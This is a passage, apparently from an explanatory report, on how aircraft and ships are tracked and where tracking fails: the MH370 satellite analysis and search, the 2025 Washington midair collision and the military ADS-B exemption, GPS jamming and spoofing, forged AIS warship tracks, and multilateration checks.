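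The points on the Earth's surface at that distance form a ring around the point directly beneath the satellite. The ring's radius, measured along the ground, is about 4,900 kilometres. The analysts put the error at no more than 10 kilometres either way. As a check, they drew a ring for the 01:07 message, when the aircraft's position was known, and it passed about 5 kilometres from that position.

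The result depends on knowing how long the terminal took to respond. The analysts found from its earlier records that a log-on request had an extra delay of 4,600 microseconds, which they subtracted to get the figure of 18,400. Without that correction, the aircraft would have appeared about 690 kilometres farther from the satellite. Locating computer chips by timing their replies also requires knowing how long they take to respond.

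The ring is precise but about 28,000 kilometres long. The aircraft's fuel and speed limited it to part of the ring, but the delay alone could not show whether it had flown north or south.

### Why the frequencies pointed south

Because of the Doppler effect, a signal arrives at a slightly higher frequency when its transmitter is approaching and a slightly lower one when it is receding. MH370's terminal adjusted its transmissions to cancel the effect of the aircraft's movement, but it calculated the adjustment as if the satellite stayed at a fixed point above the equator. The satellite actually drifted up to 1.6 degrees north and south of the equator each day, so the correction was slightly wrong, by an amount that depended partly on the aircraft's direction.

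The analysts generated 1,000 possible paths in all directions from the last radar position and calculated the frequencies each would have produced. The paths that matched the recorded values ended in the southern Indian Ocean. The team also tested its methods on known routes, using nine earlier flights by the same aircraft and 87 other aircraft in the air at the same time as MH370. This evidence makes the southern direction hard to dismiss, although Gartland (2026) notes in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* that some independent investigators still doubt the satellite data.

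The frequencies are much less useful for finding a particular place. The terminal transmitted at about 1.6 billion hertz (cycles a second), and the analysts were trying to interpret differences of a few hertz, with a tolerance of 5 hertz either way. For 01:07, for example, they knew the aircraft's true heading, and the method predicted an offset of 131.7 hertz when the station had measured 132.0. Assuming a heading 25 degrees too far to the left would have changed the prediction to 135.1 hertz, still within the tolerance. An error of 1 hertz in one of their fixed corrections moved the estimated position about 100 kilometres along the ring, so an error of 5 hertz could move it 500 kilometres.

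### What by-product signals can and can't show

The satellite messages were by-products of a communications system. Even with the transponder off, they showed that the aircraft had electrical power and kept flying for about six hours after the last radar echo, that it flew south, and roughly when it ran out of fuel.

The first officer's mobile phone provided another by-product signal. A phone tower in Penang registered it at 01:52:27, four seconds before military radar put the aircraft just south of the island. The tower recorded that the phone was on, but no call. Investigators flew a small aircraft over the area to test how high a phone could connect, but the telephone company's expert warned them not to apply the results to MH370. The contact therefore supports the radar track but doesn't establish the aircraft's altitude.

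By-product signals fall between cooperative surveillance and independent sensing. They can continue after the tracking equipment stops working because they come from a system with a different purpose, but the satellite evidence still required a working terminal on the aircraft, and the terminal produced none while it had no power. The evidence also exists only because the ground station kept a measurement that wasn't needed for its ordinary work.

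None of these signals shows why the aircraft turned, and the Malaysian investigation team said it was "unable to determine the real cause for the disappearance". The team concluded that the change of course probably resulted from manual inputs. It found no plausible mechanical or electrical failure that would explain both the route and the loss of the aircraft's systems, but without the wreckage it couldn't rule one out. It also couldn't rule out the involvement of a third party.

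The uncertainty about who was flying, if anyone was, also affects the search. The last message places the aircraft near the ring at 08:19 but does not show where it hit the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed earlier accidents and found that aircraft that went out of control usually came down within 20 nautical miles. Some airliners without engine power had glided much farther, in one case for 81 nautical miles. A search strip wide enough for a long glide would be several times larger than one based on a steep descent.

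### The search so far

Investigators began on 17 March 2014 with an area of 600,000 square kilometres. By June they had reduced it to a priority area of 60,000 square kilometres, 650 kilometres along the ring and 93 across it.

Air France 447 had been sending its position about every ten minutes, and its last report came roughly five minutes before the crash. This limited the search to a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Searchers found floating wreckage within days but took almost two years to find the main wreckage on the seabed.

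An Australian-led operation searched more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed for MH370 before the governments involved suspended it in January 2017. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, covered another 112,000 square kilometres in 2018. Malaysia then agreed to a search of a new 15,000-square-kilometre area, and the company had surveyed about 7,571 square kilometres of it by January 2026 without finding the aircraft, according to Bernama's *New Search For MH370 In Indian Ocean Yields No Clues* (2026).

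The search resumed on 6 December 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) gives the remaining area as 7,428.54 square kilometres. The ministry plans 60 days of searching, with interruptions, under an agreement that runs until 30 June 2027. Ocean Infinity receives $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing if it doesn't. Schuler (2026), in *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*, tracked the search ship by AIS. Its crew had entered "survey site" as the destination, and on 6 December the ship slowed from nine knots to four and began changing course frequently.

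Across all these operations, searchers have scanned roughly 240,000 square kilometres, four times the 2014 priority area, and have covered some of it more than once. Either the aircraft lies outside the searched area or they passed over it without recognising it.

Debris provides a separate check on the satellite analysis. A flaperon (a movable part of the wing) and two pieces of wing flap that washed up around the western Indian Ocean certainly came from MH370. Their locations fit a crash in the southern Indian Ocean, but investigators can't work out the precise spot from drifting debris either.

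### Tracking rules after MH370

In April 2014 Malaysia recommended that ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, consider a standard for tracking airliners in real time. ICAO adopted two measures, which the Malaysian investigation team reprints.

The first, which took effect in November 2018, requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft automatically at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic services receive positions less often than that. This helps airline staff avoid mistaking a projected position for a real one, provided they check when the last report arrived. But it leaves a large area to search if the reports stop. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than the area covered by the whole Australian-led seabed search.

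The second measure requires an aircraft in distress to transmit information about its position at least once a minute, without relying on the crew. At that rate, the same circle shrinks to less than 700 square kilometres. The equipment must also keep working if the aircraft loses electrical power, which makes it much harder to disable than a transponder.

When ICAO adopted this rule in 2016, it applied to aircraft of more than 27,000 kilograms that received their first individual certificate of airworthiness on or after 1 January 2021. ICAO later moved that date to 2024. Older aircraft are exempt, and many will fly without the equipment for years because airliners often stay in service for decades.

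The rule also depends on the equipment detecting a problem. MH370 may have flown normally for most of its last six hours, in which case a distress transmitter might not have transmitted until the fuel ran out. Even a signal sent that late would probably have led searchers close to the wreckage.

Both measures still rely on the airline, which does the routine tracking and must make the position of an aircraft in distress available to the authorities. Malaysia Airlines had a similar role on the night MH370 disappeared, when its staff gave controllers a position off Vietnam.

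## Aircraft allowed not to broadcast, and the 2025 Washington collision

Some aircraft can legally fly without broadcasting their positions. On the night of 29 January 2025, one such aircraft, a US Army helicopter, collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the collision was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

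The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B, and the rules did not require it to. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision, although members of Congress blamed the exemption. Investigators also found that the helicopter's transponder had been unable to broadcast ADS-B, probably since the Army installed it in 2023, and that the Army had not noticed.

### How the exemption widened

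The American rule that aircraft with ADS-B must keep transmitting has two exceptions. Air traffic controllers can tell a pilot to stop if transmitting would jeopardise safe air traffic control. The FAA can also authorise an aircraft to stop transmitting on a "sensitive government mission" for defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, but only if transmitting would compromise the mission's security or create a safety risk.

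Later documents gave the military more discretion. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, describes an agreement that the FAA and the Defense Department signed in May 2024. Under the agreement, the Secretary of Transportation could not require ADS-B equipment on special-mission aircraft. The Defense Department would keep its own list of aircraft to leave unequipped because it would soon retire them or because broadcasting would be a security risk.

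The Army brigade that flew the helicopter also had its own definition of "sensitive", so in practice it decided which of its flights the public could track. The definition included local orientation flights and training flights that used mission sites or routes. It covered the flight on 29 January, which was one pilot's annual proficiency check.

It is hard to tell how often military crews used the exemption. The brigade's definition could have covered much of its training around Washington, but 17 of the 25 helicopters in the battalion involved had broadcast recently, according to FAA records. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would order GAO to compare use of the exemption before and after reform, which suggests that lawmakers lack a reliable count.

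### The last five minutes

The helicopter, a Black Hawk with three people on board, was flying home down the Potomac River on a charted helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The route passed under the approach to the airport's runway 33. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal descent to that runway.

American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was arriving from Wichita, Kansas. At 20:43 the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, to make room for departures. He was handling both helicopters and airliners that night, on separate radio frequencies, so the helicopter and airliner crews could not hear each other.

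At 20:46 the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet 6.5 nautical miles away was circling to runway 33, but the helicopter's cockpit recording does not contain the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which made the helicopter's crew responsible for avoiding the jet. Five airliners were approaching in the dark, and the NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at the wrong one.

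An automatic conflict alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. Controllers there heard such alerts often, and one is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's recorded transmissions from the previous half hour. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of that instruction. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

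### What the helicopter transmitted

| Signal | Did the helicopter send it? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a four-digit code and altitude (Modes A and C) | Yes, from take-off until about eight minutes before the collision | Air traffic control radar |
| Replies with an individual aircraft address as well (Mode S) | Yes, for the last eight minutes, but with the wrong address | Air traffic control radar, the jet's TCAS and public tracking websites |
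| ADS-B broadcasts of its own position | No | Nobody |

The wrong address came from a broken solder joint. The error caused no confusion that night because no other aircraft nearby was using that address.

The controller could therefore see the helicopter's position and speed on his display. The NTSB found that ADS-B would not have appreciably changed the timing of his conflict alert. ADS-B could not have helped the jet's crew either, because the jet had no equipment to receive it. The jet's TCAS did detect the helicopter's transponder, and announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or level off when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, so the crew heard no such instruction.

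Radar was less useful for altitude, because the helicopter's transponder took its altitude from one of the cockpit's barometric altimeters, in steps of 100 feet. The crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, and an error like that can appear uncorrected on the controller's display.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first listed the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review that route. It also blamed heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how far off their altimeters could be. The limits of both aircraft's collision-warning equipment were a contributing factor.

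The jet's lack of a receiver probably mattered more than the helicopter's lack of a broadcast. In the NTSB's simulation, a display using ADS-B would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did. A helicopter that isn't broadcasting can still appear on such a display, because ground stations relay the radar positions of aircraft that answer interrogations.

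The helicopter's pilots could receive the jet's broadcasts on tablets, which Army crews usually strapped to their thighs. The software could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not play the alert sound, and Army pilots told investigators that they did not usually watch the tablets when flying low along the river.

### A fault that looked like permission

Investigators found that the helicopter's transponder had its ADS-B broadcast setting turned off and the wrong code entered for its time source. Seven other helicopters in the battalion had the same wrong code and had stopped broadcasting between May and December 2023, although their broadcast settings were on. They began broadcasting again once the code was corrected.

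The crew may have believed they were broadcasting. As they approached the busy airspace near the airport, they switched the transponder to Mode S, which ADS-B requires. The NTSB thinks they probably did this to make themselves visible to controllers and other aircraft, even though crews were not supposed to change modes in flight under the brigade's procedures.

So although the flight qualified for the exemption, the crew probably did not mean to use it. The NTSB blamed the undetected faults on a poor check after installation and the lack of regular inspections. The exemption probably also made the faults harder to notice, because missing data could look normal when some flights were exempt. If all the battalion's helicopters had been required to broadcast on every flight, a search of FAA records would have shown that one of them had sent nothing for two years.

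### Security, and who bears the risk

The main argument for a military exemption is that anyone with a cheap receiver can record ADS-B broadcasts. Training flights often use the routes and landing sites that crews would need in an emergency. Someone who recorded enough of these flights could work out the emergency plan, even if the real missions did not broadcast. The brigade therefore has a plausible reason to count some training as sensitive.

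But not broadcasting ADS-B did little to hide this helicopter near the airport. Once it switched to Mode S, receivers on the ground could locate it by multilateration, and its track appeared in public databases. The brigade's procedures called for the older Modes A and C on sensitive flights, which would have made public tracking harder while still letting controllers see the aircraft. That compromise is reasonable where radar coverage is good, but elsewhere a pilot who relies on an ADS-B receiver gets no warning of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

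Passengers and crews on other aircraft share the risk but have no say in the decision. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 contain 348 encounters in which an airplane came within 500 feet of a helicopter on one of the two routes the Black Hawk used that night. This count covers all helicopters, but about 79% of the helicopter tracks in a separate NTSB check of altitudes on the routes were military.

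Many helicopter operators did not know that they had been involved in close calls. A jet's crew might get a TCAS warning to climb away from a helicopter whose pilots never heard about it. Without ADS-B data, the helicopter is also harder to identify months later. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered such warnings.

Voluntary reports revealed much less than radar. The Army brigade's safety manager had received no reports of near collisions between aircraft. One reporting programme for airline pilots had 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport over almost five years. These numbers can't be compared directly with the radar count, partly because a pilot who can see the other aircraft may not think there is anything to report. The FAA already had the radar data but had not used them to count close encounters before the accident.

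### Hiding the owner but not the aircraft

Private owners may also want to avoid public tracking, because a business jet's movements can reveal a merger negotiation or help a stalker. The FAA does not let owners switch off their transponders for privacy, but it runs two programmes that limit what the public can learn.

Under Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD), an owner can ask for an aircraft to be left off websites that use the FAA's flight data. Websites that rely entirely on volunteers' receivers can still show it. The Privacy ICAO Address (PIA) programme gives an aircraft a temporary electronic address that the public registry does not link to its owner. PIA covers only flights in American-managed airspace. A patient observer may still recognise an aircraft from its home airport and usual routes.

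With either programme, controllers and nearby pilots can still see the aircraft, and the FAA still knows who owns it. When the owner's identity is the only secret, this makes the programmes a better model than letting aircraft not broadcast. They are much less useful to a military crew trying to hide a landing site, because others can still track where an aircraft with a temporary address goes.

### The bills in Congress

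In December 2025, the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would tighten the military exemption and require more aircraft to be able to receive ADS-B broadcasts. The Defense Department initially supported the bill but withdrew its support in February 2026, just before a House vote, citing the cost and risks to operational security. A majority of the House voted for the bill, but not the two-thirds that the procedure required. Leaders of the House transportation and armed services committees had proposed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, which addressed more of the NTSB's recommendations but, as introduced, had weaker requirements for receiving ADS-B.

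Negotiators agreed on the receivers first. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported on 18 November that they were still discussing the military provisions. On 7 December, the four House and Senate committees involved announced a final agreement under the ROTOR Act's name.

The agreed bill would require all aircraft that must broadcast ADS-B, including military aircraft, to receive it too (Daleo, 2026, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*). The deadline would be 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The bill makes an exception for high-security missions (ABC News, 2026, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*). It still needed votes in Congress when the committees announced the deal, so the old exemption remained in force.

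The bill would narrow that exemption as soon as it became law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying "other federal officials" would no longer qualify. The FAA would have a year to revise its regulations and agreements, and would then review the exceptions annually. The Transportation Department's inspector general would audit the FAA's oversight, and agencies using the exemption would undergo annual compliance reviews.

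These checks could matter as much as the narrower definition. The previous definition was already fairly strict, but the Army brigade could interpret it broadly, and the NTSB's account mentions no regular outside review of which flights the brigade treated as sensitive.

If everyone must report, a missing report suggests a fault or a violation, and someone can investigate. Once some parties are exempt, a missing report may also be legal, and a regulator needs a record of who is using the exemption to tell the difference. Without that record, the regulator cannot know how complete its information is. This applies to both military helicopters and classified AI computing.

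## Honest transponders reporting false positions

The Army helicopter near Washington broadcast no ADS-B position. An aircraft or ship can also broadcast a wrong position, even when its transponder works and its crew is honest, if an outsider sends false signals to the satellite-navigation receiver that supplies the position.

A receiver for GPS, the American satellite-navigation system, calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, which it finds by timing their signals. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint at the surface that a fairly small transmitter nearby can overpower them. The European, Russian and Chinese systems have the same weakness.

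An airliner usually uses the same satellite position for its ADS-B broadcast, the pilots' map and the system that warns of high ground. Checking the broadcast against the map therefore wouldn't reveal a false position, and a pilot would need to compare it with a position from a different source.

### Jamming, spoofing and forged messages

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer work out a position. Crews usually notice at once, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Observers can often tell too, because jamming tends to lower the integrity value in each ADS-B broadcast, which marks the position as unreliable. The value ranges from 0, which means the uncertainty is more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, which means the aircraft is within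 7.5 metres of the reported position, according to EASA's web page about interference (2026).

Spoofing of satellite navigation is harder to notice. Someone transmits counterfeit satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position from them. This may trigger no cockpit warning, and the integrity value can stay high. The first sign may be a clock that jumps or a "pull up" warning from the terrain system during cruise.

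A forger can write an ADS-B or AIS message and transmit it by radio, or send it to a website that collects such messages, without involving the receiver on the craft named in the message. That craft may be hundreds of kilometres away, or may not exist. Researchers have argued that forged transponder messages could make an airliner's collision-avoidance system react to a nonexistent aircraft, but Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking an aircraft collision avoidance system (TCAS)* that these researchers mention no real-life tests.

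### How common interference is

The best evidence of the trend in aviation comes from data that aircraft record automatically. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' international trade association. The 2025 figure was 57.1, so the increase may have slowed, but that figure is provisional and airlines may still add to it.

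Reports from airlines show a steeper rise. IATA (2026) received 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, while the recorded rate of signal losses rose by 43%. Spoofing is probably growing faster than jamming, but the reports may exaggerate the difference because EASA tells airlines to report every case of spoofing but lets them leave out harmless jamming.

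Totals for jamming and spoofing incidents are almost impossible to compare because they depend heavily on what people count. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites industry data showing more than 430,000 in 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives ICAO's count as 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024.

The affected area is large. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 flight information regions, the blocks of airspace into which countries divide air traffic services, as the main problem areas of the previous 30 days. The regions ranged from Helsinki to Mogadishu, with Ankara at the top of the list, and EASA marked ten of them for spoofing. In 2025 the EU's defence commissioner said that about 40% of civil flights in Europe took place in affected zones, according to BTA's *Around 40% of Civil Flights in Europe Operate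 in Areas with Jammed*. India recorded 1,951 cases of interference in the two years to November 2025, GPS World reported. In Latin America and the Caribbean, signal losses have increased significantly since September 2025, according to IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026).

IATA considers armed forces the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and most of the worst-affected areas are near conflicts. But on 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

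At sea, the Strait of Hormuz has been among the worst places for interference in 2026. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in June that interference there was easing, but in November jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

Ship-tracking data from the strait is now a poor guide to traffic. In late September, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), an official advisory to merchant ships, reported that independent tracking data showed only single-digit numbers of ships passing through, while US naval data showed an average of about 30 a day. Jamming may explain part of the gap. Ships there were also under attack, so many had good reason to switch off AIS.

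### Dallas, 2022

In 2022 something disrupted GPS reception around Dallas Fort Worth, one of the busiest airports in the United States. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) attributes the disruption to spoofing, while FAA's *Radar Modernization Proposal* (2024) mentions only GPS "anomalies". More than 230 departures were late. Pilots navigated with ground-based radio beacons, and controllers used radar to guide them.

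The disagreement about the cause matters less because controllers had radar positions measured from the ground in either case. If the aircraft lost their satellite positions, their ADS-B reports would have stopped or carried low integrity values, and radar could have filled the gap. If the receivers were calculating false positions, the ADS-B reports would have drifted away from the radar positions, and controllers could have relied on the radar.

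The FAA said the effects at Dallas, and in a similar episode at Denver, were limited only because both primary and secondary radars kept working. Without them, it thought, delays would probably have lasted for days and affected thousands of flights. The FAA made this argument while asking for $8 billion to replace ageing buildings and radars, so it had a reason to emphasize how bad the disruption could have been. But it is hard to see how controllers could have kept a busy airport running without any reliable positions.

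GAO found that the FAA cannot detect spoofing as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it. FAA officials blamed their budget. European controllers also lack tools to monitor interference in real time, according to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by the safety agency EASA and the air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL.

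Radar protected Dallas, but the effects of spoofing can persist after an aircraft flies on to places without radar. A presentation published by ICAO (2026) describes 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% sent acceptable integrity values again once they left the area. But about 10%, or roughly 40 aircraft, were still sending an integrity value of 0 when they entered oceanic airspace thousands of kilometres away, where controllers depend on the positions that aircraft report.

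Alternatives to GPS also help only if crews use them. In May 2026 a medical plane hit a mountain in NewMexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The pilots had been warned to expect the jamming. Experts said the pilots should have been able to land safely using ground-based navigation or by sight (Funk 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*). Investigators have not yet determined the cause.

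### Warships that were never there

For years, analysts at Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors activity at sea, had seen ships' AIS tracks cross Antarctica and circle in the Utah desert. Bergman's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes ships whose tracks suddenly jumped to circles near San Francisco while the ships were thousands of miles away. In all these cases, the analysts believed a real ship was transmitting from somewhere else, and they could usually work out where.

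The first examples in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* were harmless. Sailing boats appeared in the middle of the Atlantic, although the stations that had supposedly received their signals were on shore and had a range of about 60 miles. The positions came from a website that ran simulated races, and someone had fed them into a public AIS site.

Nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic on 4 and 5 February 2021, but the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. Analysts found a pattern that distinguished the false messages from real ones and searched a worldwide AIS database for it. They found the same pattern in parts of the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

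To test the method, the analysts compared tracks with satellite photographs and radar images taken at the same time. Radar shows ships at night and through cloud. They could do this for 15 vessels from seven countries. No ship was visible at any of the suspect positions. When the same vessels were sending normal AIS messages, the images showed a ship in the right place every time. This second comparison makes the result much more convincing, because it shows that the images could detect these ships and that the pattern did not also pick out genuine tracks.

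One of the vessels was the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre US Navy survey ship that AIS showed heading for the Baltic in September 2020. A radar image of its reported position showed two fishing trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but no survey ship. Four days after its track entered the Baltic, the real ship was off Virginia.

The other tracks, more than 80 of them, remain suspected fakes because no satellite was overhead at the right moment. The analysts also do not know who made them. Shore stations, not satellites, supplied all the suspect positions, which suggests that somebody inserted the messages into the data feeds without transmitting them at sea. If so, the crews of nearby ships would have seen nothing unusual.

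Some of the tracks showed 11 warships from NATO and allied countries entering Russian or disputed waters, which could have caused serious trouble. On 18 and 19 June 2021, the British destroyer HMS *Defender* was in port at Odesa, Ukraine, but AIS showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Witnesses and a live harbour webcam showed that it had not moved.

On 23 June the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters Russia claims. Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. The ship kept AIS on, probably to show that its transit was lawful. Global Fishing Watch points out that if the ship had turned AIS off, a forger could have shown it much closer to shore. So AIS gave the ship some protection against a false account of its movements, even though someone had forged its AIS track days earlier.

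Forged tracks can still mislead people for a while. In November 2026, the US Navy was blockading Iranian shipping, and at about that time President Trump was threatening to sink any Iranian ship that tried to get through. During the blockade, an Iranian oil tanker with no previous record appeared on AIS and seemed to pass the blockade, according to Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). The monitoring group TankerTrackers soon said the tanker did not exist, and satellite images showed no such ship, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026).

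### Catching a false position

Multilateration locates a transmitter from the times at which its signal reaches several receivers, whatever position the message contains.

Suppose two receivers, A and B, are 60 kilometres apart, and an aircraft's broadcast reaches A 100 microseconds before it reaches B. If the aircraft transmits at time t₀ and its distances from the receivers are d_A and d_B, the signal arrives at A at t₀ + d_A/c and at B at t₀ + d_B/c, where c is the speed of light. Subtracting one from the other gives

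d_B − d_A = c × 100 microseconds ≈ 30 kilometres

The time of transmission cancels out, so the aircraft doesn't have to report it. On the straight line between the receivers, the aircraft would be 15 kilometres from A and 45 from B. Many points off that line are also 30 kilometres closer to A than to B, and they form a curve called a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the aircraft is where the two cross. A fourth can determine its altitude.

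Comparing a signal's arrival times at two receivers is enough to expose many false positions. If the broadcast places the aircraft halfway between the receivers, the signal should reach both at the same moment, and a gap of 100 microseconds would prove the position wrong. The same method can expose a forged message by tracing it to a transmitter on the ground.

The receivers' clocks have to agree closely, because an error of one microsecond changes the measured path difference by 300 metres. Some ground systems take their time from navigation satellites, and EASA warns that jamming and spoofing can affect those systems too. A multilateration network that depended on satellite time could therefore fail during the interference it was supposed to detect.

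A ground station with a directional antenna can also check whether a signal comes from the direction of the reported position. Similarly, an aircraft with a multi-element antenna could detect spoofed satellite signals, because genuine ones arrive from all over the sky, while a spoofer's usually come from one place. According to the action plan by EASA and EUROCONTROL, European standards specialists have only just begun to evaluate such antennas for airliners.

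To find false positions, EASA looks for aircraft whose successive positions would require an impossible speed. To find jamming, it looks for several aircraft in one area whose integrity values fall after a long period of good ones. Both methods use the aircraft's own broadcasts, as do public interference maps. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) says that people often misread these maps. EASA's methods work well for interference that affects a whole area, but they can miss a single false track that, like the fabricated warship tracks, moves at a plausible speed.

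All the tests based on radio signals need a signal to examine, but primary radar and satellite images do not. They can therefore show that a craft is absent from its reported position, provided they would have detected it there. In one satellite image, the trawlers visible beside the *Heezen*'s reported position showed that the ship would have been visible too. An echo at the reported position proves only that some craft is there.

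### Why the radars stayed

In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration decided to switch off its long-range primary radars, and a report set out how to move en-route traffic to a transponder-only system by 2002. The agency had not finished the change by September 2001, when controllers in Boston followed American 11 by its primary radar echo.

ADS-B revived the idea of saving money by retiring radars. The FAA expected to retire some once ADS-B became its main tracking system, but later abandoned that expectation (Carey, *FAA No Longer Expected To Retire Radars*). In 2017 it planned to keep secondary radar and multilateration as backups, but had not decided how much primary radar it needed (AIN, 2017).

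By 2024 the FAA had decided to invest in new radars and proposed to modernise 377 systems with an average age of 36 years. These included all of its secondary radars (up to 343) but only 34 of its 230 primary radars. In January 2026 the government went further and announced contracts to help replace up to 612 radars by June 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Radar Contracts* (2026). The FAA owned 618 radars in 2024, so the contracts could cover almost the whole network.

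The FAA has given several reasons for keeping radar. Radar provides a backup if satellite navigation fails. It also detects aircraft that do not send ADS-B because their equipment is missing, faulty or badly installed, as the FAA's *The Terminal and Enroute Surveillance Technical Refresh Portfolio* explains. Only primary radar can detect military and police aircraft that fly with their transponders off.

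In its 2024 proposal, the FAA gave more weight to wrong reports from cooperative aircraft than to silent transponders. It would have replaced all its secondary radars but few of its primary ones, and secondary radar is a good defence against false satellite positions but not against silent transponders.

The advice from European authorities is not compulsory. EASA's July 2026 bulletin recommends that air traffic services make their surveillance resilient to interference and be ready to guide aircraft by radar where they have it. The action plan assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future and that nobody can fit a technical solution to every type of aircraft in the short term.

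### Sincere errors and lies

An airliner affected by spoofing and a tanker whose crew falsifies its own position can broadcast equally false reports. The remedies are different.

| Why the position is false | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider spoofs the craft's receiver | Better receivers and a second means of navigation | Penalties for the crew, or signed messages |
| An outsider forges a message | Signed messages | Penalties for the crew, or better receivers |
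| The crew falsifies the position | Independent sensing, backed by penalties | Better receivers, or signed messages |

The authentication planned for VDES, the alternative to AIS, should expose a phantom warship. But a ship with a spoofed receiver would still validly sign the false position it reports.

Penalties deter false reports only from people who know their reports are false. They could do harm if they made honest crews reluctant to mention strange readings, since the authorities rely on those crews to learn about new kinds of spoofing. Similarly, if a developer miscounts its training compute in good faith, a law against lying does not help it find the mistake.

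The positions of neighbouring craft can often show whether a false report comes from interference or from the crew. Interference usually affects every receiver in the area, so if a ship's position jumps at the same moment as its neighbours' positions, the crew is probably honest. If it jumps alone while the ship is near a sanctioned port, there is more reason to suspect the crew. But where interference is constant, as it has been near Hormuz, a dishonest crew can blame it. A satellite image may prove that the ship was not at its reported position, but not whether the crew knew the report was false.

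## Fishing fleets counted by satellite radar

In most cases so far, investigators were looking for one particular aircraft or ship. Fisheries researchers have used radar satellites to count whole fleets and compare the totals with AIS records. Their results are probably the best available measurements of how much a cooperative tracking system misses.

One study found that fishing vessels hide up to 6% of their activity by disabling AIS. Another found that about 75% of industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. Both can be right because the first figure is a share of activity and covers only disabled AIS, while the second is a share of vessels and includes those missing for any reason.

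### Deliberate gaps and poor reception

Satellites often lose a ship's AIS signal even when the crew has left the transponder on. In crowded waters, ships' transmissions interfere with one another. Satellite coverage also varies by place and time, and a ship leaving the coast can drop out of the data once it is out of range of shore stations. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these gaps from deliberate ones.

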